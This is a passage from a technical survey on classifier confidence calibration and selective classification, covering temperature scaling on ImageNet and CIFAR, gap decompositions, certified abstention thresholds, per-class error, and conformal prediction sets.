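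### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports AUROC before and after temperature scaling for 26 ImageNet models. AUROC rose for 23 of them. ResNet-50 had the largest gain, from 80.53% to 85.93%, while ViT-H/14 increased only from 87.28% to 87.53%. The next table groups the models by family and sorts the families by their ECE before scaling.

| Family | Models | Average ECE before scaling | Average change in AUROC (points) | Range |
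|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 16.46% | +2.9 | +2.46 to +3.12 |
| EfficientNet | 4 | 15.72% | +1.9 | +1.25 to +2.90 |
| ResNet | 4 | 15.26% | +1.8 | −0.09 to +5.40 |
| Swin | 6 | 5.85% | +0.9 | +0.62 to +1.15 |
| ViT | 5 | 4.40% | +0.5 | +0.25 to +0.80 |
| CLIP | 3 | 1.96% | 0.0 | −0.08 to +0.04 |

The AUROC gains follow the initial calibration error exactly across model families and roughly within the ResNets. ResNet-50 started with an ECE of 41.15% and gained 5.40 points, while ResNet-101 started at 13.56% and gained 1.78 points. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 started at 2.71% and 3.63%, and their AUROC fell by less than 0.1 points.

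The reversals were common for ResNet-50. Its accuracy of about 81% on 25,000 test images gives roughly 97 million pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predictions, so a rise of 5.4 points means that the order improved in at least 5 million of these pairs.

The networks with the largest gains probably improved because they were underconfident. ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 40%, which left 60% of the probability for the other 999 classes. Correcting this requires a temperature below 1, which takes probability mostly from classes far below the top. Confidence then depends less on the total probability of hundreds of implausible classes and more on the few classes close to the top. If a close second class is a better sign of a mistake than many implausible ones, the ranking of predictions by confidence improves. In the example with A and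 B, this is the move from the right column to the left. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, since the families also differ in architecture and training.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling changed the AUROC of every convolutional network by less than 0.1 points. The three CLIP models gained 0.7 to 1.3 points on the same CIFAR-100 images, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the small changes.

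Correcting a large calibration error doesn't reorder predictions much when there are few classes. The RoBERTa text models had an average ECE of 16% on a task with three classes and 20% on one with ten, but their AUROC rose by less than 0.3 points. Their remaining ECE was high, which suggests that the fitting procedure may have stopped early, so a better temperature might have changed the order more. Overall, AUROC changes substantially only when there are many classes and the temperature has to move far from 1.

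### The gap to perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot come to a more negative conclusion about temperature scaling. They measure how far a classifier's selective accuracy falls below that of perfect ordering. For a network with accuracy $a$, perfect ordering gives a selective accuracy of 100% up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective-classification gap at coverage $c$ is

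$$\Delta(c)=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{a}{c}\Bigr)-\text{acc}(c)$$

where $\text{acc}(c)$ is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC. They prove an upper bound on the gap at each coverage, with five terms:

$$\Delta(c)\le e_{\mathrm{Bayes}}+e_{\mathrm{approx}}+e_{\mathrm{rank}}+e_{\mathrm{stat}}+e_{\mathrm{misc}}$$

| Term | Source of the gap | What can reduce it |
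|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Accepted inputs on which even the best possible classifier would err | Cleaner labels, less ambiguous inputs |
| Approximation | The network is worse than the best possible classifier | A larger or better trained network |
| Ranking | The confidence score accepts the wrong inputs | A score with a better order |
| Statistical | Chance error from a finite test set, proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ | More test examples |
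| Miscellaneous | Imperfect optimization, and test data unlike the training data | Better training, adaptation to new data |

The ranking term is the one that abstention depends on most directly. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that the prediction on input $x$ is correct, $A_c$ the set of inputs the system accepts, and $A_c^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. Then

$$e_{\mathrm{rank}}=\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid X\in A_c]$$

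In the earlier example with clear and ambiguous photographs, the network is right on every clear photograph and on half of the equally common ambiguous ones, but gives them all the same confidence. At 75% coverage, the system can only accept photographs at random, so its selective accuracy is 75%. If its confidence scores separated clear photographs from ambiguous ones, it could accept all the clear ones and half the ambiguous ones, and be right 83.3% of the time. The ranking error is therefore 8.3 points. Perfect ordering would give 100%, which is 25 points above the system's accuracy. The other 16.7 points of that gap would remain even with the best score, because nobody can tell in advance which ambiguous photographs the network will get right.

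The example also shows that the five terms overlap, so they can add up to more than the gap. The Bayes term is 25 points because the accepted photographs have an unavoidable error rate of 25%, and adding the ranking error gives 33.3 points, which is more than the actual gap. The terms can suggest where to look for improvements, but they don't measure each cause's share of the gap.

Rabanser and Papernot also tried to vary the causes separately. Increasing the language model Gemma 3 from 4 to 12 billion parameters reduced the average gap on the MMLU exam from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, which doesn't fully separate ambiguous questions from hard ones.

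### Calibration and ranking on CIFAR-100

To test what calibration does to the gap, they trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain training examples as training proceeds and adds an extra class for abstaining. The ensemble averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks. Rabanser gives these figures, where the gap is the average over all coverages:

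| Confidence from | Small CNN, ECE | Small CNN, gap | ResNet-18, ECE | ResNet-18, gap | WideResNet-50, ECE | WideResNet-50, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected softmax | 14.2% | 0.086 | 5.2% | 0.033 | 6.6% | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8% | 0.085 | 4.5% | 0.033 | 5.0% | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 11.6% | 0.081 | 3.4% | 0.028 | 4.6% | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.9% | 0.065 | 2.6% | 0.026 | 3.0% | 0.026 |

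The clearest case is the small convolutional network (CNN), where temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but hardly changed the gap. The ensemble had a slightly higher calibration error than the scaled network (1.9% against 0.8%) but reduced the gap by a quarter. Self-adaptive training left most of the calibration error but still reduced the gap a little. The choice of network mattered more than any of these methods, since an uncorrected ResNet-18 had less than half the gap of the small CNN.

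The other two networks are a weaker test of temperature scaling. Their ECE fell by only 0.7 and 1.6 points, so the fitted temperature may have been close to 1 or poorly chosen. A temperature close to 1 can't change the ranking of predictions by confidence much.

An ensemble can change how inputs rank by confidence because it uses information that a single network's logits don't contain. Five networks may each be 90% confident about two photographs, but agree on the class of the first and disagree on the class of the second. Averaging their predictions lowers the confidence only for the second. The ensemble requires five training runs, and five forward passes for every input.

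Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a classifier's internal features contain information about errors that its confidence misses. They trained a small network on those features to predict whether each answer would be wrong, then compared its predictions with the classifier's own estimate of error, one minus the confidence. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew substantially during the classifier's training for the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but stayed near zero for the ensemble and for self-adaptive training. On CIFAR-10 it stayed near zero for every method. The CIFAR-100 network's features therefore seem to contain signs of error that its confidence doesn't reflect. But the comparison uses squared error, which penalizes estimates that are too high or too low as well as those that rank answers in the wrong order, so a large advantage doesn't by itself prove that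 the confidence ranks answers poorly.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies agree where they overlap. Both tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, and in both, temperature scaling barely changed the order. The large gains come from ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, and from networks that were very underconfident. Rabanser and Papernot ran no experiments on ImageNet. Their largest image task was classifying cars into 196 models.

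Their broader point still holds despite the ImageNet results. A single temperature adds no information about an input. It only changes how much distant rival classes count relative to close ones, and once that balance is right, further calibration does not improve abstention. Among the ImageNet families trained on labelled images, average AUROC ranged from 82.3% to 85.9% before scaling and from 85.2% to 86.5% after. Scaling mostly raised the weak families to the level of the others, and all of them remained far from 100%.

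Temperature scaling can still help abstention. For an underconfident network with 1,000 classes, it can improve the order of predictions by confidence with little computation. But the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it minimizes log loss, which doesn't measure this order directly. The order got slightly worse for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

### Excellent calibration with many ties

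Other corrections improve the overall level of confidence even more, but they don't improve how confidence ranks the predictions. The next table compares several of them on the ImageNet ResNet-50. TvA fits one calibrator to the confidence alone and keeps the predicted class.

| Correction | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.15% | 80.53% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.25% | 85.93% |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 1.23% | 86.91% |
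| Isotonic regression, TvA | 0.68% | 80.49% |
| Bayesian binning (BBQ), TvA | 0.66% | 80.52% |
| Histogram binning, TvA | 0.55% (average of four ResNets) | 79.96% |

TvA isotonic regression reduces calibration error by 40 points but leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is unavoidable for any method that passes the confidence through a single non-decreasing curve, because the curve can move two predictions closer together, farther apart or into a tie, but cannot reverse their order.

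One-versus-rest isotonic regression isn't bound by this limit, because it fits a separate curve for each class. It has the highest AUROC on 22 of the 26 ImageNet models. It also changes some predictions, but ResNet-50's net accuracy loss of 0.4 points is probably too small to explain a 6-point rise in AUROC, so most of the improvement is likely to be real. An AURC for the same models would settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

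Despite its low ECE, TvA histogram binning lowers the AUROC of all 26 models, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. It returns only ten different confidence values, so many predictions tie. In the example with eight predictions, two bins divided at 0.8 would each contain three correct predictions and one error. Binning would then assign 75% confidence to every prediction, which would give an ECE of zero on these data but an AUROC of 50%.

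Histogram binning lowers AUROC more when most confidences are close together. On a set of food reviews with three classes, TvA histogram binning lowered the AUROC of RoBERTa-large from 87.88% to 75.30%. Most of the model's confidences were probably near 100%, which would have put nearly all the predictions in a few bins.

Ties also restrict the choice of coverage. If the top bin contains 60% of the images, a system can't use the scores to select only the most confident 40%, because every image in the bin has the same score. Rabanser and Papernot suggest adding a little random noise to the scores, which allows any coverage but picks at random within the bin. Breaking the ties by the original confidence would also allow any coverage, and would keep the original order within the bin.

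Different corrections can fix the level and the order of the confidences. One could first scale the logits, which improves the order for ResNet-50, and then apply TvA isotonic regression to the new confidences, which should bring the ECE below 1% with almost no loss of AUROC. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* recommends histogram binning for calibration, but temperature scaling or isotonic regression when the application has to rank its predictions.

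In the same study's figures, vector scaling raises AUROC on 16 of the 26 ImageNet models but falls short of temperature scaling on 21. These comparisons are approximate because vector scaling can change predictions. Rabanser and Papernot, however, read the study as showing that vector scaling consistently lowers AUROC, and therefore advise against using it for abstention.

### From 523 classifiers to later work

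The distinction between level and order also matters when choosing a network. In 2023, Galil and colleagues compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on ECE, AUROC, AURC and the coverage each network could reach at a required accuracy. A group of ViT models performed best. One reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. At 47% coverage, it would answer 23,500 of 50,000 images and get about 235 wrong.

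A competing network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, couldn't reach either accuracy at any coverage, so errors must have been too common even among its most confident predictions. Neither raising the threshold nor using a calibrator that only adjusts the overall level of confidence can solve this problem. AUROC may not reveal it either, because it averages over all pairs, and a few errors among the most confident predictions affect only a small share of them.

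Researchers have since questioned how to measure the order. Galil and colleagues recommended AUROC because AURC also rewards accuracy, but Rabanser and Papernot point to several studies in which the two measures rank classifiers differently. They also describe a measure that Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024. It weights the curve by coverage, so the most confident predictions count less. Like AUROC, it would rate the two orders in the eight-prediction example as equal, so anyone building a system that answers only when it is most confident would still need to check the curve itself.

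Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can improve it. Both are possible because the effect depends on how a particular correction changes the order of predictions by confidence.

Hu shows that one model can be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking its predictions by confidence. Before any correction, the language model OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B (12.7% against 16.8%) but a much higher AURC (0.246 against 0.082). Part of the AURC difference arises because Gemma is more accurate. Subtracting the AURC that perfect ranking would give at each model's accuracy leaves about 0.19 for OLMo and 0.07 for Gemma. If people review the least confident half of the texts, Gemma's error rate on the rest is 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all texts, while OLMo's is 24.7%, compared with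 32.2%.

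## Setting thresholds and choosing scores for abstention

A hospital can accept a classifier's answers only when their confidence is above a threshold, or it can show the confidence to a doctor, who will treat a 70% chance of disease differently from a 99% chance. The doctor needs calibrated confidence, and so does a hospital that expects a 95% threshold to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%.

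### How a threshold of 0.95 can let through 9% errors

With perfectly calibrated confidence, a rule that answers only above 0.95 would be wrong at most 5% of the time, because predictions at every accepted level would be right at least 95% of the time. A small ECE doesn't justify the same promise. Suppose a network makes 10,000 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap × share of predictions |
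|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 2,000 | 97.0% | 91.0% | 1.2 points |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 4,000 | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.2 points |
| Below 0.80 | 4,000 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 0.2 points |

The ECE is 1.6%, as low as that of Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt after temperature scaling. But 180 of the 2,000 accepted predictions are wrong, an error rate of 9%. The ECE also averages over the other 8,000 predictions, which are almost perfectly calibrated, and this hides the 6-point gap between confidence and accuracy among the accepted predictions, the only ones that matter for the rule.

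A stricter threshold allows a larger gap between average confidence and accuracy among accepted predictions. If the threshold lies on the edge of a bin, this gap can be as large as the ECE divided by the coverage. Here that is 1.6% divided by 0.2, or 8 percentage points. At 5% coverage, the same ECE would allow a gap of 32 points.

Underconfidence instead makes a classifier abstain on inputs it would have classified correctly. The underconfident ImageNet ResNet-50 is right on 81% of images, but its average confidence is 40%, so at most 42% of all images can have confidence above 0.95.

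### Choosing the threshold from held-out errors

A safer method ignores what the scores promise and counts errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network, a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect m labelled examples that the network did not see in training, and sort them by confidence.
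2. Set the threshold at the middle example, and count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate from n and k.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat with the middle of the remaining range, for about $\log_2 m$ rounds in all.

The bound is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}$$

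The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. The division on the right corrects for using the same data repeatedly. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound.

With 25,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the search takes 15 rounds. Certifying a 5% error rate then requires at least 188 accepted examples even if the network gets all of them right. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about that many ImageNet images to set thresholds for a ResNet-50 and tested them on about 25,000 others:

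| Target error | Error on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 86.8% |

The procedure uses the confidences only to sort the examples, so calibration has no effect on the guarantee. But a poor ordering reduces coverage, because errors among the most confident predictions raise the threshold.

The proof is weak because it applies a bound for thresholds fixed in advance, while the search uses the labels to choose which threshold to try next. This is harmless if the true error rate always falls as the threshold rises, but for some networks it doesn't. Cattelan and Silva (2023) show in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that the error rate of EfficientNet-V2-XL never drops below 5% and rises again at low coverage.

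Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the condition by fixing a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each candidate, they test the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the target. One option is to run each test at level δ divided by the number of candidates. With 1,001 candidates, δ = 0.1 and a 5% target, a threshold can then pass only if it accepts at least 180 examples, even when none of them are errors. The other option is to test the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This lowers the minimum to 45, but the list has to begin at a threshold that accepts at least that many examples, or the first test fails and no threshold is certified.

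How a score ranks examples matters more when the calibration set is small. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has to meet a 5% error target with a correction for 315 candidate rules. By the same formula, a rule must then accept at least 171 examples if none of them is wrong, or 220 if one is. With 250 calibration images, a rule that accepts a single confident mistake must therefore accept at least 220 of the 250. *ShiftGuard* could not certify any threshold with so few images for a score based on distance to the class average in the network's feature space, or for a combination of distance, confidence and entropy. With 1,000 images, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of test images at an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 80.6% and 2.2% for the combination. These results come from one training run on ten classes.

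All these guarantees assume that later inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. They also apply only to the average error across all accepted predictions, so a doctor still can't assume that an individual prediction with 97% confidence has a 97% chance of being correct.

### Calibrating only the accepted predictions

A system can also abstain for the doctor's sake, by withholding predictions whose confidence is unreliable. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call the goal selective calibration. If $g(x)=1$ means that the system accepts input $x$, the condition is

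$$P(Y=\hat y\mid \hat p=p,\ g(X)=1)=p\quad\text{for every } p$$

Selective calibration can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a network assigns 70% confidence to two groups of images and is right 99% of the time on the first and 70% on the second. A rule that selects for accuracy would keep the first group, while one that selects for calibration would keep the second, because the network's confidence matches its accuracy there.

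Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a small network, the selector, to decide what to accept. Its inputs include the confidence and several measures of how unusual the image is. For each pair of examples $i$ and $j$ in a batch, the main part of the loss adds

$$g_i\,g_j\,(c_i-\hat p_i)^2(c_j-\hat p_j)^2\,k(\hat p_i,\hat p_j)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, $g$ is the selector's output between 0 and 1, and $k$ is large when the two confidences are similar. Accepting two examples with similar confidence that are both far from the outcome is therefore expensive. A second term keeps the selector from rejecting everything.

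This loss is only an upper bound on the error that Fisch and colleagues want to reduce. A perfectly calibrated prediction at 70% has an average squared difference of 0.21, while one at 95% has 0.05. Training therefore pushes the selector somewhat toward withholding uncertain predictions, even when their confidence is right.

To prepare for unfamiliar data, the selector trained on altered copies of the images and was tested on other kinds of corruption. The test data were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as lung scans from a different hospital. Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error was 18% to 25% lower than with baselines such as selection by confidence. On ImageNet, the selector's inputs did not include the predicted class or the full probability vector because there were too many classes, so it could not learn directly that, say, "husky" predictions are overconfident.

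### Fitting the selector and the temperature together

Fisch and colleagues fitted the temperature before training the selector. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) fitted both at once, so the calibrator only has to suit the inputs the system keeps.

No single temperature suits both the sharp and the blurred photographs in the earlier example. Selection alone doesn't help, because the uncorrected network is overconfident on both. Fitting the temperature by log loss before selecting gives a compromise that is wrong for both. But a system that abstains on the blurred photographs and uses the right temperature for the sharp ones, 1.32, has no calibration error. Zollo and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-class model with a group of outliers, where only a joint fit of selector and temperature reaches zero error.

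Zollo and colleagues prefer a log loss on whether the prediction was correct, weighted by the selector's output. Fitting the selector and temperature jointly beat every calibrator used alone in seven of eight tests on ImageNet and tumour images, at coverages from 75% to 90%. It also beat fitting the temperature first and the selector second. The selector's flexibility did not explain these gains, because a network of the same design, used as a calibrator and fitted to the same 2,000 ImageNet images, had an ECE of 26%.

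Results varied more when the test data differed from the calibration data. The next table gives averages over coverages from 50% to 100%. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, and CIFAR-100-C is a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. In the first two rows, the classifier accepts every input.

| Method | RxRx1, ECE | RxRx1, accuracy | CIFAR-100-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy |
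|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.8% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.5% | 27.4% | 4.1% | 43.8% |
| Temperature, then selection by confidence | 7.1% | 35.3% | 4.8% | 55.3% |
| Temperature, then trained selector | 3.6% | 21.9% | 3.0% | 50.7% |
| Temperature and selector together | 3.9% | 21.8% | 2.6% | 50.0% |

Most of the improvement on RxRx1 comes from the temperature, and the joint fit is slightly worse there than the two-step version. Zollo and colleagues suspect that the best temperature for the accepted images changed between the calibration and test data.

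The accuracy columns matter more for choosing a method. Selection by confidence raised accuracy on both datasets but also raised the calibration error. On RxRx1, the trained selector lowered both. Accuracy fell below that of answering everything because the selector withheld many confident predictions that were right more often than average. Such a selector suits a user who acts on the probabilities themselves, but not one who wants few errors.

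### Scores with a better order

For fewer errors at the same coverage, the score has to rank predictions better. Several candidates need only the logits. The simplest is the logit margin, the top logit minus the second highest. Cattelan and Silva propose another, the normalized maximum logit:

$$s(x)=\frac{z_{\hat y}-\bar z}{\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{K}|z_j-\bar z|^{q}\Bigr)^{1/q}}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average logit and $q$ is chosen on held-out images. The score is close to 1 when one logit stands far above all the others. When two logits are equally high and the rest are near the average, it falls to $2^{-1/q}$, or 0.84 for $q=4$. A large $q$ makes the many low logits almost irrelevant.

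Cattelan and Silva compared such scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, with 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They rescaled the AURC so that 0 means perfect ordering and 1 means random ordering. Two of the networks show how much the best choice can differ:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Confidence, temperature chosen by log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
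| Confidence, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the normalized maximum logit removes more than 60% of the excess over perfect ordering. With this score, the network reaches a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. On VGG16, both the margin and the normalized maximum logit make the ordering worse.

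Temperature scaling alone achieves most of the gain on EfficientNet-V2-XL if the temperature is chosen to minimize AURC. Minimizing log loss gives a temperature that is much less useful for ranking. At very low temperatures, only the closest rival class noticeably affects the confidence, so confidence ranks inputs almost as the logit margin does. These scores therefore probably help because they give implausible classes less weight, as temperature scaling did when it improved the ranking for the underconfident ResNet-50.

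Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained noticeably from a new score, and the other 26 did best with plain confidence. A user can tell which group a network is in by comparing scores on held-out images, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune $q$ on ImageNet. Once each network had its best score, its AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy, so the poor rankings that Galil and colleagues found in some accurate networks came mostly from the score.

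The normalized logit kept its advantage over softmax confidence on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on clean photographs could maintain that accuracy at the second of five corruption levels by answering 52.3% of images when softmax confidence was used to select them, or 58.6% when the normalized logit was used. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes two margin-based scores for shifted data, including inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

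### Why label smoothing damages the order

Label smoothing is one likely source of these bad rankings, although it improved the calibration of language models in Huang and colleagues' experiments. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT on ImageNet and varied only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at full coverage but raised it at lower coverage, and more smoothing raised it further. To reach a target of 1% error, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image.

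A network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would rank its predictions as before, since smoothing lowers high probabilities without reordering them. Real networks fit some inputs better than others, and here the training signal matters. Let $\pi_{\hat y}$ be the true chance that the prediction is correct. The average slope of the loss with respect to the top logit is $f_{\hat y}-\pi_{\hat y}$ without smoothing. If smoothing spreads a share ε of each label evenly over all K classes, it adds

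$$\varepsilon\Bigl(\pi_{\hat y}-\frac1K\Bigr)$$

Training moves logits against the slope, so this term pushes the top logit down. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time, but only 0.050 for one that is right half the time. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit more for predictions that are likely to be right than for doubtful ones, and some mistakes end up with higher confidence than correct answers.

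Normalizing the logits after training repairs most of this. Label smoothing suppresses the top logit less when the prediction is wrong, so mistakes keep relatively high top logits. Normalization counteracts this by reducing confidence more when the top logit is high. On ImageNet, it recovered nearly all the coverage lost to smoothing, with no retraining. Xia and colleagues note that many of the accurate networks with poor rankings in earlier benchmarks had used label smoothing. Cattelan and Silva also suspect mixup, which trains on softened labels too.

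### What one threshold does to single classes

Even a well-ordered score can serve some classes badly. Suppose a network predicts "zebra" for 900 images and "wolf" for 100, and one threshold applies to both:

| Predicted class | Images | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 900 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Wolf | 100 | 30 | 6 | 20.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 830 | 22 | 2.7% |

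The system meets a 5% error target overall, but it withholds 70% of the wolf predictions and is wrong on a fifth of those it accepts. These errors barely affect the overall error rate because so few accepted predictions are wolves.

Fisch and colleagues saw a similar effect with lung scans. The most confident predictions were mostly for patients with a very low risk of cancer, so selecting by confidence withheld predictions for a disproportionate share of the patients who developed it. Doctors most need estimates for these patients. Their trained selector treated patients who developed cancer and those who didn't more evenly.

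*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) links this kind of failure to calibration, using models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from X-rays and health records. Each condition is a separate yes-or-no question, so the study doesn't directly test a choice among hundreds of classes. The main model's AUROC for telling patients with a condition from those without it was 0.739 on all patients, but averaged only 0.705 over different coverages when the model withheld its most uncertain predictions. Temperature scaling left that average unchanged, as expected with two classes.

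The model's ECE averaged 2.1%, but its calibration error was 49.2% among patients who had the condition and 8.9% among those who didn't. Conditions with a higher error among the patients who had them also tended to gain less from selection, or to lose more. This pattern held for three model designs.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study grouped patients by their true label. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 5% probability. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet among the patients who have the condition, its predictions are 95 points below the true rate of 100%. Rare conditions therefore score badly on this measure even when the probabilities are right. They also leave few positive cases among the accepted patients, which makes the AUROC unstable. Rarity alone could produce much of the correlation. In the same study, giving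 rare conditions more weight in training improved the average AUROC under selection to 0.764, even though it worsened overall calibration, raising the ordinary ECE to 4.9%.

Setting a separate threshold for each class can address uneven errors, but guaranteeing an error rate for each class requires far more data than guaranteeing one overall. With 25 accepted calibration images of a class and no errors among them, the upper bound on the error rate is 8.8% at δ = 0.1. If the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, the bound rises to 31%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% for every class would take at least 180 accepted images per class, all classified correctly, or 180,000 in total.

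### Prediction sets instead of abstention

When a system can't tell whether an image shows a wolf or a husky, it could also return both labels. Conformal prediction builds such sets of labels with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the true class. One simple version records the probability that the network gave to the true class of each of n calibration examples. For a 90% guarantee, it finds a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for n. The set for a new image then contains every class whose probability reaches the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the set has at least a 90% chance of including the true class.

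The guarantee does not require calibration, but the size of the sets depends on it. This is clearest in a second version, which adds classes from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 90% and a network with 1,000 classes has 60% confidence in its top class. If one other class has the remaining 40%, the set has two members. If the 40% is spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the set has about 750 members, which is no more useful than abstaining. Small errors in hundreds of tiny probabilities can therefore make the sets much larger.

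As with a single threshold, the 90% is an average over all images, and the sets may include the true class for nearly every zebra but only half the huskies. A per-class guarantee requires a separate cutoff for "husky", from calibration pictures of huskies alone. With n of them, the method needs the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th highest probability, where α is the allowed failure rate. For 25 pictures, the results are:

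| Guarantee for each class | Cutoff with 25 pictures |
|---|---|
| 90% | The second-lowest probability |
| 95% | The lowest probability |
| 99% | None, so every set must include the class |

At 99%, the same applies to every class, and each set contains all 1,000. At 95%, a single odd or mislabelled picture sets the cutoff. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's official labels to be wrong, or about three in every 25 pictures. If a picture mislabelled "husky" has a husky probability near zero, "husky" will appear in almost every set.

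Even the 90% guarantee is an average over possible draws of the 25 calibration pictures, so a particular class can fall below it. An unlucky draw makes the cutoff too high, and among 1,000 classes, about 27 would have sets that include the true class less than 80% of the time. Pooling similar classes, such as all dog breeds, would give each cutoff more examples, but the guarantee would hold only for dogs on average, not for huskies specifically.
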